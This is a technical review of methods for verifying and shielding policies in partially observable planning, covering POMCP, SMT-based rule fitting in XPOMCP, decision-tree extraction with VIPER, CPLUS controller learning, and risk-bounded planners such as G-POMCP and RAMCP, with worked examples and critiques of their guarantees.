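Norman, Parker and Zou (2017), in *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems*, use a numerical method to verify requirements and synthesise policies for POMDPs. It calculates values for a finite grid of beliefs, derives upper and lower bounds from them, and refines the grid if the bounds are too far apart. They built it into the model checker PRISM, and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) also describes PRISM's method for POMDPs as a grid-based approximation.

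*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then uses the SMT solver Z3 to verify the tree. In a simplified game of Pong, Z3 found a starting position from which the tree could lose. After a small repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Z3 checks the policy but does not construct it, and the agent sees the full state.

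In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for a short, readable program that imitates a neural network, for example to drive a simulated racing car. They model the task as a POMDP. They set the program's numerical parameters mainly with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method, and tried SMT solving only as an alternative. They search for a program that earns high reward and verify properties of it afterwards.

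The fifth work, *Planning for Hybrid Systems via Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Cashmore, Magazzeni and Zehtabi, 2020), appears from its title to use SMT to construct plans for systems that combine discrete and continuous change. The title does not mention partial observability.

| Work | Synthesises or verifies | Uses SMT | Partial observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | both | no | yes |
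| Wang and colleagues | synthesises | yes | yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | verifies a learned policy | yes, to verify | no |
| Verma and colleagues | synthesises by imitation, then verifies | as an alternative tool | yes |
| Cashmore and colleagues (going by the title) | synthesises plans | yes | not mentioned |

These citations do not refute the claim, but five examples cannot prove that nobody has done something. The list leaves out the online version of bounded policy synthesis, which is also from 2018.

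The claim is also narrow. Mazzi and colleagues say only that no SMT solver synthesises a policy with guarantees for a planner like POMCP. Researchers had already combined POMCP with formal methods in other ways. Mazzi and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Newaz, Chaudhuri and Kavraki that uses POMCP with statistical model checking, which tests a requirement on many sampled runs, and they themselves use a MAX-SMT solver to learn rules from POMCP's past decisions.

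### Five possible reasons for the gap

When Mazzi and colleagues make the claim, they give only one reason, that SMT-based synthesis scales poorly. Other parts of their papers point to more specific obstacles, and two more follow from how the methods work. Some of these obstacles are fundamental, and others are engineering problems.

**There is no complete policy to check.** Mazzi and colleagues give this reason in both papers. Running POMCP in advance for every possible history soon becomes too slow. With two possible observations per step, a 20-step policy requires about a million decisions, or 12 days at one second each. Pac-Man has 1,024 possible observations, so the same 12 days would cover only three steps. With no limit on the number of steps, the list of histories is infinite.

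POMCP plans online and by design never computes a complete policy, so an SMT solver has no complete policy to check. But a safety guarantee does not require one. For example, a shield based on a winning region works whatever the planner does later.

**The SMT encoding needs probabilities, which POMCP's simulator does not provide.** This reason is an inference, as Mazzi and colleagues describe the simulator as a strength of POMCP and do not connect it with the lack of SMT-based synthesis. The constraints in bounded policy synthesis contain the transition and observation probabilities, but a simulator returns only samples. If nobody can look inside the simulator, requirements that must hold with certainty cannot be guaranteed even in principle, because no number of samples can prove that an event is impossible.

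If the designer wrote the simulator, extracting the probabilities is an engineering problem. This is trivial for the tiger problem, because the whole model fits in a few lines. The rules of Pac-Man are also known, but an encoding that lists every state would be far too large.

**Particles can miss unlikely but dangerous states.** Mazzi and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that POMCP sometimes estimates the risk of an action wrongly, especially when it has few particles. If a dangerous state has probability $p$, the chance that $K$ independently drawn particles all miss it is $(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.001$ and $K = 1{,}000$, this is 37%. The planner needs about 4,600 particles to have a 99% chance of including the state.

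A state that is missing from the particles may never come back. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger five more times on the left than on the right. The probability that the tiger is on the right is then 0.00017, and there is an 84% chance that none of 1,000 independently drawn particles has it there. If none does, all later particles will also have it on the left, because the tiger does not move while the agent listens. This holds even if the next ten sounds all come from the right. Silver and Veness reduce the problem in their larger tests by adding slightly altered particles, for example by moving a ghost in Pac-Man to a random place.

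A solver that treated the particles as the full belief support could therefore "prove" that a dangerous action is safe. Using more particles makes this error less likely, which can be enough for a probability threshold, but an almost-sure requirement has to account for every possible state, and no finite number of random particles is guaranteed to include them all. However, if an explicit model is available, the agent can track the exact support separately and use the particles only to estimate rewards.

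**Each decision has a short time limit.** Mazzi and colleagues mention time limits as a reason for using few particles, and they criticise SMT solving for scaling poorly. We infer from these two points that a solver may miss the deadline for a decision. POMCP can stop at any moment and return its best action so far, whereas an SMT solver that stops early may have no answer.

This is mainly an engineering problem. The online method of Wang and colleagues is already fast enough for small problems such as Tag. A designer can also do the slow computation before execution starts, as with a shield, or keep a proven plan as a fallback in case the solver does not finish.

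Better planners may widen the gap, though. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Think Fast and Far* that existing online planners tend to do poorly when they have to look more than 15 steps ahead, and that most of them try every action at every belief they sample. Their planner samples whole sequences of actions instead, and they tested it on problems that require up to 3,000 steps. An SMT encoding of a single plan of that length would need 3,000 copies of the belief.

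**An average return does not prove that an action is safe.** This reason is also an inference. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger two more times on the left than on the right. Opening the right door then has an expected return of about 6.7 and a 3% risk of meeting the tiger. An action with a guaranteed reward of 6.7 and no risk would have the same value. POMCP stores only the average, so it cannot distinguish the two.

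POMCP could easily also record how many simulations end in disaster. Turning this count into a reliable bound for a probability threshold is a problem of engineering and statistics. But no finite number of simulations can establish an almost-sure requirement, because a disaster that never occurs in them may still be possible.

The count also describes a different policy from the one the agent follows. Simulations include exploratory actions and random rollouts, while the real agent searches again before every action. In the fifth simulation above, the rollout opened the right door just after a sound from the right, which a well-informed agent would not do. Such simulations make the count overstate the risk. The count can also be too low, because a later search may run out of time and choose a dangerous action that was rare in the earlier simulations.

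## Extracting a checkable description from an existing policy

Synthesis starts with a requirement and searches for a policy that satisfies it. Another approach is to start with a good policy, obtained by any means, derive a simpler description of its behaviour, and then either prove something about the description or force the agent to follow it. Reinforcement learning or a planner such as POMCP can find the policy, and both scale much better than a solver. However, a proof about the description does not automatically apply to the original policy, so the guarantee may not hold if the original policy controls the agent.

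### From a neural network to a tree or a program

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether a ball is to the left of a paddle. Each path through the tree is a set of linear inequalities, which an SMT solver handles well. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER, an algorithm that turns a neural network into such a tree.

The simplest way to extract a decision tree from a neural network policy is to record the network's actions and fit a tree to them. But the tree makes small mistakes that lead to states the network never visited, for which there are no examples. VIPER therefore runs the tree, looks up the network's action in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training data and fits a new tree. It repeats this process many times. The process comes from an earlier algorithm called DAGGER. VIPER also weights each example by the difference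 in value between the best and worst actions in that state, so states where a wrong move loses the game count the most. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed one with 7,967.

The proof that a tree never loses is for a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and the paddle guards the bottom. A game can last forever, but checking 40 steps is enough, because if every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from that point. Z3 searches for a 40-step run in which the ball doesn't return. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and appeared to play perfectly, but Z3 found a losing start with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding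 a node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, although the second repair changes the game and not the policy. Z3 proved each repaired version correct in under five seconds.

Their other proofs are weaker. For a cart that balances a pole, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. For the full Atari game they had no equations of motion, so they computed only how far a state can change before the tree's action changes. This took about three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took up to 11 minutes on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

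All these results are about the trees. In toy Pong, the original network did not lose from the start where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would lose from another. The proof covers the agent only if it uses the tree to play.

A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace any single decision of a VIPER tree but cannot follow a deep tree as a whole. For a simulated running robot, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes.

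Verma and colleagues extract short programs instead. The user writes a sketch, a grammar that limits the form of the program. For a racing car, the sketch allows several standard feedback controllers and conditions for switching between them. One resulting program controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors, and sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track. The search looks for programs whose actions match the network's on a growing set of recorded histories, and stops when the reward no longer improves. It does not take safety into account. Verma and colleagues verified several properties of the finished programs with standard symbolic tools, but the search cannot use the result of a failed check. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later method called PROPEL can produce either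 programs or trees.

### A proved program as a backup for the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, make the proof part of the search and keep the network in use. Their main example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Its state consists of the angle $\eta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$. The algorithm first fits a simple program to the network, for example one that applies the force $-12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$. To prove that this program is safe forever, it looks for a function $E$ on states such that

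- $E(s) > 0$ in every unsafe state,
- $E(s) \leq 0$ in every initial state, and
- $E(s') \leq E(s)$ whenever the program takes the system from $s$ to $s'$.

A run that starts with $E \leq 0$ can then never reach an unsafe state. The function is a polynomial, and a convex optimisation solver finds its coefficients.

If the solver finds no such function, the algorithm tries again with a smaller region of initial states. Once it has a proof for one region, it picks an initial state outside the proved regions and fits another program there. Z3 checks whether the regions together cover all initial states. The result is a program with several branches, each with its own proof. The search may never finish, but it succeeded within about 20 minutes on all 15 test systems, which had 2 to 18 variables.

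During execution, the network proposes an action and the shield predicts the next state. If that state lies in the proved region, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program chooses the action. The guarantee therefore covers the network and the program together, not the network alone. When the pendulum had to stay within 23°, the unshielded network failed 60 times in 1,000 simulated runs. With the shield it never failed, and the program intervened only 65 times in five million steps. The network is worth keeping because the programs are slower to settle. In a self-driving task, the program alone took 3.5 times as many steps as the shielded network.

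The proof requires known equations of motion and an agent that observes its state. A planner such as POMCP has only a belief about the state, and it runs a full search for each decision, so querying it at thousands of chosen points would be slow.

### Fitting rules to a planner's decisions

XPOMCP, the method of Mazzi and colleagues, uses decisions that POMCP has already made. Its input is a trace, a list of steps that each contain a belief and the action POMCP chose. An expert writes a rule template, which fixes the form of the rules but leaves the thresholds open. For the tiger problem, let $r$ and $l$ be the agent's beliefs that the treasure is behind the right and the left door. The template is:

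- Listen exactly when $r \leq y$ and $l \leq y$.
- Open the right door exactly when $r \geq x$.
- Open the left door exactly when $l \geq x$.
- Hard constraint: $x > 0.9$.

A MAX-SMT solver, here Z3, then chooses $x$ and $y$. Each combination of a rule and a recorded step gives one soft constraint. If POMCP took the rule's action at that step, the rule's condition has to hold for the belief. If POMCP took another action, the condition has to be false. The algorithm adds a dummy variable to each constraint, so that the constraint reads "the rule fits this step, or the dummy is true". The solver minimises the number of true dummies, which is the number of constraints that the rules fail to fit. (The 2023 pseudocode has the test for negating a condition the wrong way round. The version that Mazzi and colleagues published in 2021 is correct.)

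Suppose the trace has six steps, and in the fourth the planner opens a door without having listened:

| Step | Belief $r$ | Action | Constraints on $x$ | Constraint on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | listen | $x > 0.5$ | $y \geq 0.5$ |
| 2 | 0.85 | listen | $x > 0.85$ | $y \geq 0.85$ |
| 3 | 0.97 | open right | $x \leq 0.97$ | $y < 0.97$ |
| 4 | 0.50 | open left | $x \leq 0.5$ and $x > 0.5$ | $y < 0.5$ |
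| 5 | 0.15 | listen | $x > 0.85$ | $y \geq 0.85$ |
| 6 | 0.03 | open left | $x \leq 0.97$ | $y < 0.97$ |

Three rules and six steps give 18 soft constraints. The table leaves out those that any sensible threshold satisfies. In step 4, the belief is the same for both doors, so no threshold can explain why the planner opened the left one rather than the right. The solver can satisfy at most 16 constraints, with $x$ above 0.9 and at most 0.97, and $y$ at least 0.85 but below 0.97. Setting $y$ below 0.5 to fit step 4 would violate the constraints of the three listening steps.

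Many values of $x$ and $y$ are equally good by this count, so a second optimisation moves the thresholds as close as possible to the observed beliefs without changing which constraints hold. This gives $x = 0.97$ and $y = 0.85$. XPOMCP obtained 0.966 and 0.847 from a real trace of a faulty planner. The rules do not cover beliefs between these two values because the trace contained none.

The hard constraint matters when mistakes are common. If the trace also contained three steps in which the planner opened the right door at a belief of 0.85, they would outnumber the two listening steps at that level of confidence. Without the hard constraint, the solver would lower $x$ to 0.85, and the resulting rule would allow the mistake.

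### Telling a mistake from a near miss

A step that breaks a rule is not necessarily an error, since the template is only an approximation and POMCP's particles make its beliefs slightly noisy. XPOMCP therefore measures how far the belief is from one that would satisfy the rule. It generates 1,000 random beliefs that do, and finds the nearest one by the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\right)^2},$$

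which lies between 0 and 1. If the distance is at least a tolerance $\tau$, the decision counts as unexpected. Opening a door at a belief of 0.96 when the rule requires 0.97 gives a distance of only 0.02. Step 4 in the example has a distance of 0.43, far above the tolerance of 0.045 that worked best on one set of tiger traces.

To test the detection, Mazzi and colleagues made POMCP unreliable by giving it too small an exploration constant $c$. The right value for the tiger problem is 110, and lower values make the planner settle on an action too early. An exact policy showed which steps were wrong. They compared XPOMCP with isolation forest, a general method for finding unusual data points. Average precision is 1 if a method ranks every wrong step above every right one:

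| Constant $c$ | Wrong steps | Average precision, XPOMCP | Average precision, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.986 | 0.057 |
| 65 | 2% | 0.999 | 0.539 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.987 | 0.333 |

XPOMCP took about 14 seconds per trace of 1,000 runs, and isolation forest took less than one second. The comparison mainly shows the value of the expert's template, because isolation forest receives no information about what a good policy looks like. Isolation forest also assumes that errors are rare, which is not true at $c = 40$. An expert could have done about as well in this test without a solver. Beliefs in the tiger problem jump from 0.85 to 0.97, so a hand-set threshold of 0.9 would separate the same steps.

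The fitted thresholds are more informative in larger problems. In Rock Sample with 11 rocks, the template sets a threshold for how confident the rover must be that a rock is good before sampling it, with a hard minimum of 0.8. With 262,144 particles, the fitted threshold was 0.835 and the rover never sampled below it. With 2,048 particles, the rover took 237 unsafe samples and the solver lowered the threshold to 0.801. A threshold this close to the hard minimum is a sign that the planner takes more risk than the expert wants.

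### Using the rules as a shield

The fitted rules can also restrict POMCP while it is running. Before each search, the shield checks each available action and allows it if no rule covers it, if the current belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is within the tolerance $\tau$ of satisfying it. If no action is allowed, the agent takes a default action that the expert considers safe, such as listening. Otherwise, POMCP searches as usual, except that every simulation must start with an allowed action. Later actions are unrestricted because each simulation follows a single particle and has no belief to check.

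A risk-aware shield adds a hard constraint on the probability of an undesired outcome. In one of the test domains, a robot drives along a path of eight segments, each of which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. It chooses among three speeds. At full speed, the probability of a collision is 2.8%, 11% or 25%, depending on the segment. If $p_0$ is the belief that the segment is clear and $p_2$ that it is heavily obstructed, the template allows full speed exactly when $p_0 \geq x_1$ or $p_2 \leq x_2$, with the hard constraint

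$$0.028\,x_1 + 0.11\,(1-x_1-x_2) + 0.25\,x_2 < 0.05.$$

In the fourth domain, a robot must cross 35 segments without running out of battery. Its battery holds ten units of charge, each segment uses one unit with probability 0.8, and the battery sensor is unreliable. The expert works out the probability of reaching the next charging station. If the station is three segments away, a robot with one unit left reaches it only if neither of the first two segments uses any charge, which has probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$. With two units, the probability is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and with three or more it is 1. XPOMCP then fits the probability below which the robot should recharge, which was about 0.99.

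Mazzi and colleagues injected faults in all four domains, fitted rules to the faulty planner's traces, and ran the same planner again with the shield. In Rock Sample, the fault was too few particles. The table shows the mildest and the most severe case in each domain:

| Domain | Planner | Return without shield | Return with shield | Blocked actions | Time to fit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
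| Tiger | correct | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 | 10–12 s |
| Tiger | $c = 40$, not 110 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 | 10–12 s |
| Rock Sample | 16,384 particles | 13.01 | 13.14 | 15 | 23 s |
| Rock Sample | 2,048 particles | 8.83 | 10.25 | 237 | 23 s |
| Speed | correct | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 | about 50 s |
| Speed | $c = 50$, not 103 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 | about 50 s |
| Battery | correct | 46.8 | 48.8 | 6 | 3 s |
| Battery | $c = 5$, not 60 | 30.3 | 42.5 | 155 | 3 s |

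The tiger shield repairs the planner completely because its rules describe the whole optimal policy. In the speed problem, the rule covers only full speed, but the badly tuned planner also makes mistakes at lower speeds. The small gain at $c = 50$ is not statistically significant, and correcting $c$ would help far more than shielding. In Rock Sample, a shielded planner with 2,048 particles did as well as an unshielded one with 4,096, in a little over half the time.

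Fitting is fast even for large problems because the solver doesn't use the model. It takes the beliefs in the trace as plain numbers, and the template has at most four unknown thresholds. The number of dummies grows with the length of the trace, not the number of states. XPOMCP therefore avoids the scaling problem of SMT-based synthesis, but leaving out the model also limits what the solver can prove.

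### What a fitted rule guarantees

Z3 guarantees that the thresholds satisfy the hard constraints and fit as many steps as possible. The agent's safety depends on what the expert wrote and how the shield uses it, and either can weaken the intended limit.

The speed rule does not enforce its 5% limit. The hard constraint applies the risk formula to the two thresholds, but the rule allows full speed if either condition holds. With the fitted values $x_1 = 0.910$ and $x_2 = 0.011$, a robot that believes a segment is lightly obstructed with probability 98.9% and heavily obstructed with probability 1.1% satisfies the second condition, even though its collision risk is about 11%. Applying the formula to the current belief at every step would fix this. The reported risks also do not match the printed formula. For the thresholds fitted at $c = 50$, the paper reports a risk of 4.6%, but the formula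 gives 5.2%, which breaks the hard constraint.

The shields' tolerance of $\tau = 0.1$ loosens the limits further. In the tiger problem, with a fitted threshold of 0.966, it allows the agent to open a door at a belief of about 0.897, slightly below the expert's minimum of 0.9. If the fitted threshold had been just above 0.9, the shield would have allowed openings at 0.80, and so after a single sound. A designer can avoid this by applying the tolerance only to the fitted thresholds, not to the hard limits.

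The description of the battery shield also doesn't match the algorithm. Mazzi and colleagues write that the shield forces the robot to recharge when its chance of success is too low. As printed, the algorithm checks each action only against the rule for that action. Moving has no rule, so the robot could always move on. To force a recharge, the shield would need a rule that blocks moving.

Even a perfectly enforced rule limits actions only at particular beliefs, while a temporal-logic requirement applies to the whole run. If a run contains only one risky action, the rule also limits the risk of the whole run. An agent that opens one door per run, and only at a belief of at least 0.966, meets the tiger with probability at most 0.034, provided its beliefs are exact. With several risky actions, the risk accumulates. The speed robot makes 35 decisions per run, and a 5% risk at each would give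 an 83% chance of at least one collision. A shield also doesn't necessarily ensure progress. In Rock Sample, only sampling has a rule, so the shield would never stop a rover that moves back and forth without sampling any rock.

The experiments do not fill this gap, because they report the shielded planners' returns but not the number of collisions or empty batteries. The unshielded speed robot failed in 31 of 100 runs at $c = 50$, and it would be useful to know how many of these failures the shield prevented.

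The method also needs an expert who knows what form the rules should take. Mazzi and colleagues point to a newer approach, based on inductive logic programming, that learns the rules themselves from traces. It needs much more data, and they say it is not easy to combine with limits on risk.

### Learning a controller from a planner and checking it

Chakraborty and colleagues obtain a guarantee for whole runs by extracting a complete finite-state controller. The controller must avoid bad states forever with a probability above a threshold $\alpha$. Their method, CPLUS, combines the online planner DESPOT with the model checker Storm and uses no SMT solver. Like POMCP, DESPOT samples possible futures.

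CPLUS adapts L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton through queries:

1. The algorithm asks DESPOT which action it would take after various histories, and stores each answer so that the same history always gets the same action.
2. It arranges the answers in a table with a row for each sequence of past observations and a column for each possible continuation. If two rows contain the same actions in every column, the algorithm treats the two pasts as one memory state. This yields a controller.
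3. Storm calculates the probability that the controller stays safe forever. If it is above $\alpha$, the algorithm returns the controller.
4. Otherwise, Storm lists enough unsafe runs to show that the controller breaks the limit. The algorithm searches these runs for a point where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions. It adds a column for the continuation that revealed the difference, which splits a memory state, and returns to step 2.
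5. If the two never differ on these runs, DESPOT's own policy is also unsafe, and the algorithm reports failure.

In an example by Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot on a 4×3 grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1. DESPOT's first action is to move right, so the first controller has one memory state and always moves right. Storm finds that four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ in the first four steps alone. After the learner adds a column to its table and makes further queries, the controller has four memory states. It moves right three times, then alternates between two safe cells by going up and down. It stays safe with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, above the required 0.7.

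DESPOT maximises discounted reward, so CPLUS gives it a reward of −1 for entering a bad state and 0 otherwise. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, entering a bad state after 50 steps counts for only 8% as much as entering one immediately. DESPOT may therefore neglect distant dangers, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge. This can cause CPLUS to fail but not to return a wrong result, because Storm checks the undiscounted probability.

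CPLUS is certain to succeed if DESPOT's policy is safe by a small margin and regular, meaning that some finite-state controller makes exactly the same choices. In the tiger problem, a planner that always opens a door at a lead of two sounds is regular, but one that waits for an extra sound in every new round is not, because it has to count without limit. Random sampling can also be a problem, because DESPOT may choose differently after similar histories when two actions are almost equally good. Storing the answers preserves these differences without making them follow a pattern. A user cannot tell in advance whether these conditions hold, but they are not necessary, since CPLUS stops as soon as any of its controllers passes the check, even if that controller differs from DESPOT's policy.

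Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's own belief exploration, with a time limit of 600 seconds. In the card problems, the agent draws cards at random and has to guess which card is missing from a small deck or appears in it twice. The times show how long each method took to reach the threshold:

| Problem | States | Threshold | CPLUS | Memory states (CPLUS) | PAYNT | Belief exploration |
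|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 50 moves and a turn | 154 | 0.99 | 139 s | 53 | failed | 1 s |
| Missing card, deck of five | 306 | 0.5 | 45 s | 118 | failed | 8 s |
| Duplicated card, deck of four | 197 | 0.5 | 225 s | 356 | failed | under 1 s |
| Duplicated card, deck of five | 356 | 0.5 | failed | – | failed | 93 s |
| Refuel, 6×6 | 270 | 0.5 | 5 s | 3 | 0.07 s | 289 s |

CPLUS can find controllers with far more memory than PAYNT can handle, because it determines what to remember instead of searching through all controllers of a given size. PAYNT is much faster when little memory is enough. On random 20×20 grids with a threshold of 0.5, PAYNT solved four of five instances in about 0.01 seconds each, while CPLUS solved none. Belief exploration found no useful policy on any of the random grids, since it could not guarantee safety beyond the beliefs it had explored.

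Wherever CPLUS met a threshold, PAYNT or belief exploration met it too, so Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that CPLUS solves problems that are hard for existing tools holds only for each tool separately. CPLUS has a clearer advantage in producing a small, verified controller. For the duplicated card in a deck of four, belief exploration produced a model with 2,526 beliefs. When CPLUS queried Storm's policy instead of DESPOT, it condensed that policy into a verified controller with 108 memory states. An agent running such a controller needs almost no computation and no longer has to plan.

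DESPOT can plan in very large models, but CPLUS has so far handled only models with a few hundred states. Storm needs the transition probabilities for every combination of model state and controller memory state. The table also needs an entry for each possible observation after each recorded past, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that CPLUS scales poorly with the number of observations. Their benchmarks have at most 66 observations, compared with 1,024 in the version of Pac-Man that POMCP can play.

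## Adding guarantees to POMCP and other approximate planners

POMCP can choose actions by sampling and still give a guarantee if a method other than sampling determines which actions are safe. Planners of this kind have existed since 2017. They differ in how much they compute before the agent starts, what they check during the search, and whether the guarantee still holds when the particles contain errors.

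### A minimum payoff for every run

If the mining robot from the first section maximises its expected payoff, it fails in one run out of ten. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) excludes such failures by requiring every possible run to earn a discounted payoff of at least a threshold $t$. Its planner, G-POMCP, searches for the highest expected payoff among the policies that meet this requirement.

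The robot also has a safe mining mode, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. Mined ore is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.5, so success yields 50 at the first attempt and 25 at the second. If $t$ is 5, the best policy tries the safe mode up to twice and then uses the sensor. This policy earns 37 on average and 6.25 in the worst case, whereas starting with the sensor earns 25 in every run.

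Before execution, G-POMCP computes the future value $x_B$ of every belief support $B$ that can occur. This is the highest payoff that some policy can guarantee from there. The worst case does not depend on probabilities, so the algorithm treats the environment as an opponent that picks the least favourable observation:

$$x_B = \max_a \min_o \big(r(B,a) + \gamma\, x_{B'}\big),$$

where $B'$ is the support after action $a$ and observation $o$. The algorithm starts with all values at 0 and applies the equation repeatedly. If no reward is negative, every round gives a lower bound on the true values, so a designer can stop early without endangering the guarantee. The equation assumes that the agent can tell its reward from what it observes.

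Each node of the search tree stores its exact belief support and the payoff still required. G-POMCP allows an action only if its reward plus the discounted future value covers the required payoff after every possible observation. For the mining robot, the required payoff doubles with each step because of the discount factor, from 5 to 10 to 20. Another attempt in safe mode guarantees 12.5, which covers 5 and 10 but not 20. After two failures, G-POMCP therefore allows only the sensor, which guarantees 25. The robot's belief is the same after one failure as after two, so a policy based only on the belief could not treat the two cases differently.

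The planner applies the same filter to real actions, simulated actions and rollouts. Since it updates the supports by set operations rather than from the particles, the guarantee holds however badly the particles represent the belief.

A payoff threshold can be stricter than a temporal-logic requirement because it sets a deadline. A robot that repeats the safe mode until it works mines the ore with probability one and earns 37.5 on average, but its worst-case payoff is 0 because it might fail for ever. G-POMCP would reject this policy for any positive threshold. A threshold can also be too lax about late disasters. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, listening for ever gives a total payoff of −20. With a threshold of −25, the agent may open either door after 59 listening actions, whatever it has heard, because meeting the tiger that late lowers the total payoff by less than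 5.

On a Rock Sample problem with 10,207 states, the computation before execution took 184 seconds and each decision took 0.8 seconds. In a hallway where traps spin the robot around, raising the threshold from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average payoff from about 7,137 to 6,161.

### Accepting a limited risk

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt et al., 2018) allows the payoff to fall below the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. Its planner, RAMCP, computes nothing in advance. Alongside POMCP's search tree, RAMCP grows a second tree containing only the simulated histories that reached the threshold, with their exact beliefs and probabilities. It counts everything outside this second tree as failure, so its bound on the risk starts at 1 and falls as the simulations find more successes.

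Suppose the mining robot needs a payoff of at least 40, which it can get only by succeeding at the first attempt. A simulation in which the safe mode works adds a branch with probability 0.6 and lowers the bound on risk to 0.4. A simulation in which the mode for type 1 ore works adds a branch with probability 0.9 and lowers the bound to 0.1, the smallest risk that any policy can achieve.

RAO\*, an older planner for chance-constrained POMDPs, instead assumes as little risk as possible in the parts it has not explored. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues with a risk limit of 2/3, RAO\* stops early and estimates a risk of 1/4 for a policy whose real risk is 3/4.

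After each search, RAMCP solves a linear program to find the random mixture of actions with the highest expected payoff within the limit. The program also returns how much risk the agent may still take after each observation, and this becomes the limit for the next step. If the second tree contains no policy within the limit, RAMCP minimises the risk instead and can report that it has no guarantee. If the bound after the first search is $u$, the probability of missing the threshold is at most $u$ or $\alpha$, whichever is larger. (The discussion of the experiments calls this figure a lower bound on the observed risk, but by the theorem it is an upper bound.)

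Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on a hallway with 67,584 states, allowing 5 seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later decision. At a risk limit of 0.41, its average reward was 1,167, compared with 645 for the best deterministic policy it could find. A limit of 0.41 is far too loose for a safety requirement, and tighter limits require a larger second tree. The exact belief updates in that tree are already the main bottleneck, and they require the model's probabilities, so a simulator alone is not enough.

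*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* introduced CC-POMCP in the same year. The algorithm needs only a simulator, but it limits only the expected cost, so a policy that meets the limit can still lead to disaster on rare occasions.

Newaz, Chaudhuri and Kavraki combined POMCP with statistical model checking in 2019. The number of sampled runs limits what statistical model checking can establish. If 299 independent runs contain no violation, one can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is below 1%. A planner that repeats this test before each of 50 actions needs about 688 runs per test for 95% confidence in all 50 results together.

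*Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning* (2017) constructs a supervisor, which restricts the agent's actions much as a shield does, and uses a modified POMCP as the checker. To check an "until" requirement with a deadline, the modified POMCP gives a reward of 1 to simulated runs that satisfy it and 0 to all others, so the expected reward equals the probability of satisfaction. A finite search only estimates this probability and may miss the most dangerous sequence of actions. CPLUS, the 2026 method of Chakraborty and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the sampling planner to suggest actions and a model checker to verify the controller learned from them.

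Mazzi and colleagues later claimed that SMT-based synthesis had never been applied to planners such as POMCP. The methods from 2017 to 2019 are consistent with that claim because none relies on an SMT solver. G-POMCP uses value iteration (the paper cites a game solver built on Z3, but only as an alternative), RAMCP uses linear programming, and Newaz and colleagues use sampling.

### Winning regions inside the search tree

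Later in 2023, *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) used an SMT solver to provide the guarantee for POMCP. Before execution, the iterative method of Junges, Jansen and Seshia, which runs on Z3, computes a winning region. POMCP then maximises reward using only actions that keep the belief support inside this region. The requirement is almost-sure reach-avoid. The claim by Mazzi and colleagues therefore no longer holds, but this later work, which cites their paper, does not show that the claim was wrong when they made it.

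In their example, a robot crosses a 6×6 grid on slippery ground. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the flag, −1 for each step, and only −5 for hitting an obstacle. Unshielded POMCP drove the robot into an obstacle in the fifth cell of the top row. With such a low penalty, taking a longer route offered little benefit.

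Sheng and colleagues apply the shield in two ways, one of which is prior pruning, where the planner checks the available actions once before each search. Suppose the particles place the robot in cell 2 or 3 of the top row. Moving east could take it to cell 3, 4 or 5. One of these cells contains the obstacle, and no support that includes the obstacle is winning, so the planner removes this action.

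The simulations can still run into obstacles at later steps, and the averages then include returns from futures that the shielded robot will never experience. On-the-fly backtracking therefore also checks every simulated step. Whenever a new particle takes a node's particle set out of the winning region, the planner removes the action that led there.

### What the particles can miss

Both versions treat the particles as the belief support. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that, with prior pruning, the particles may miss an unsafe state, so that the shield wrongly allows an action. They add that a large enough particle set can offer safety guarantees. This is too optimistic for an almost-sure requirement, because even their 10,000 particles can miss a possible state.

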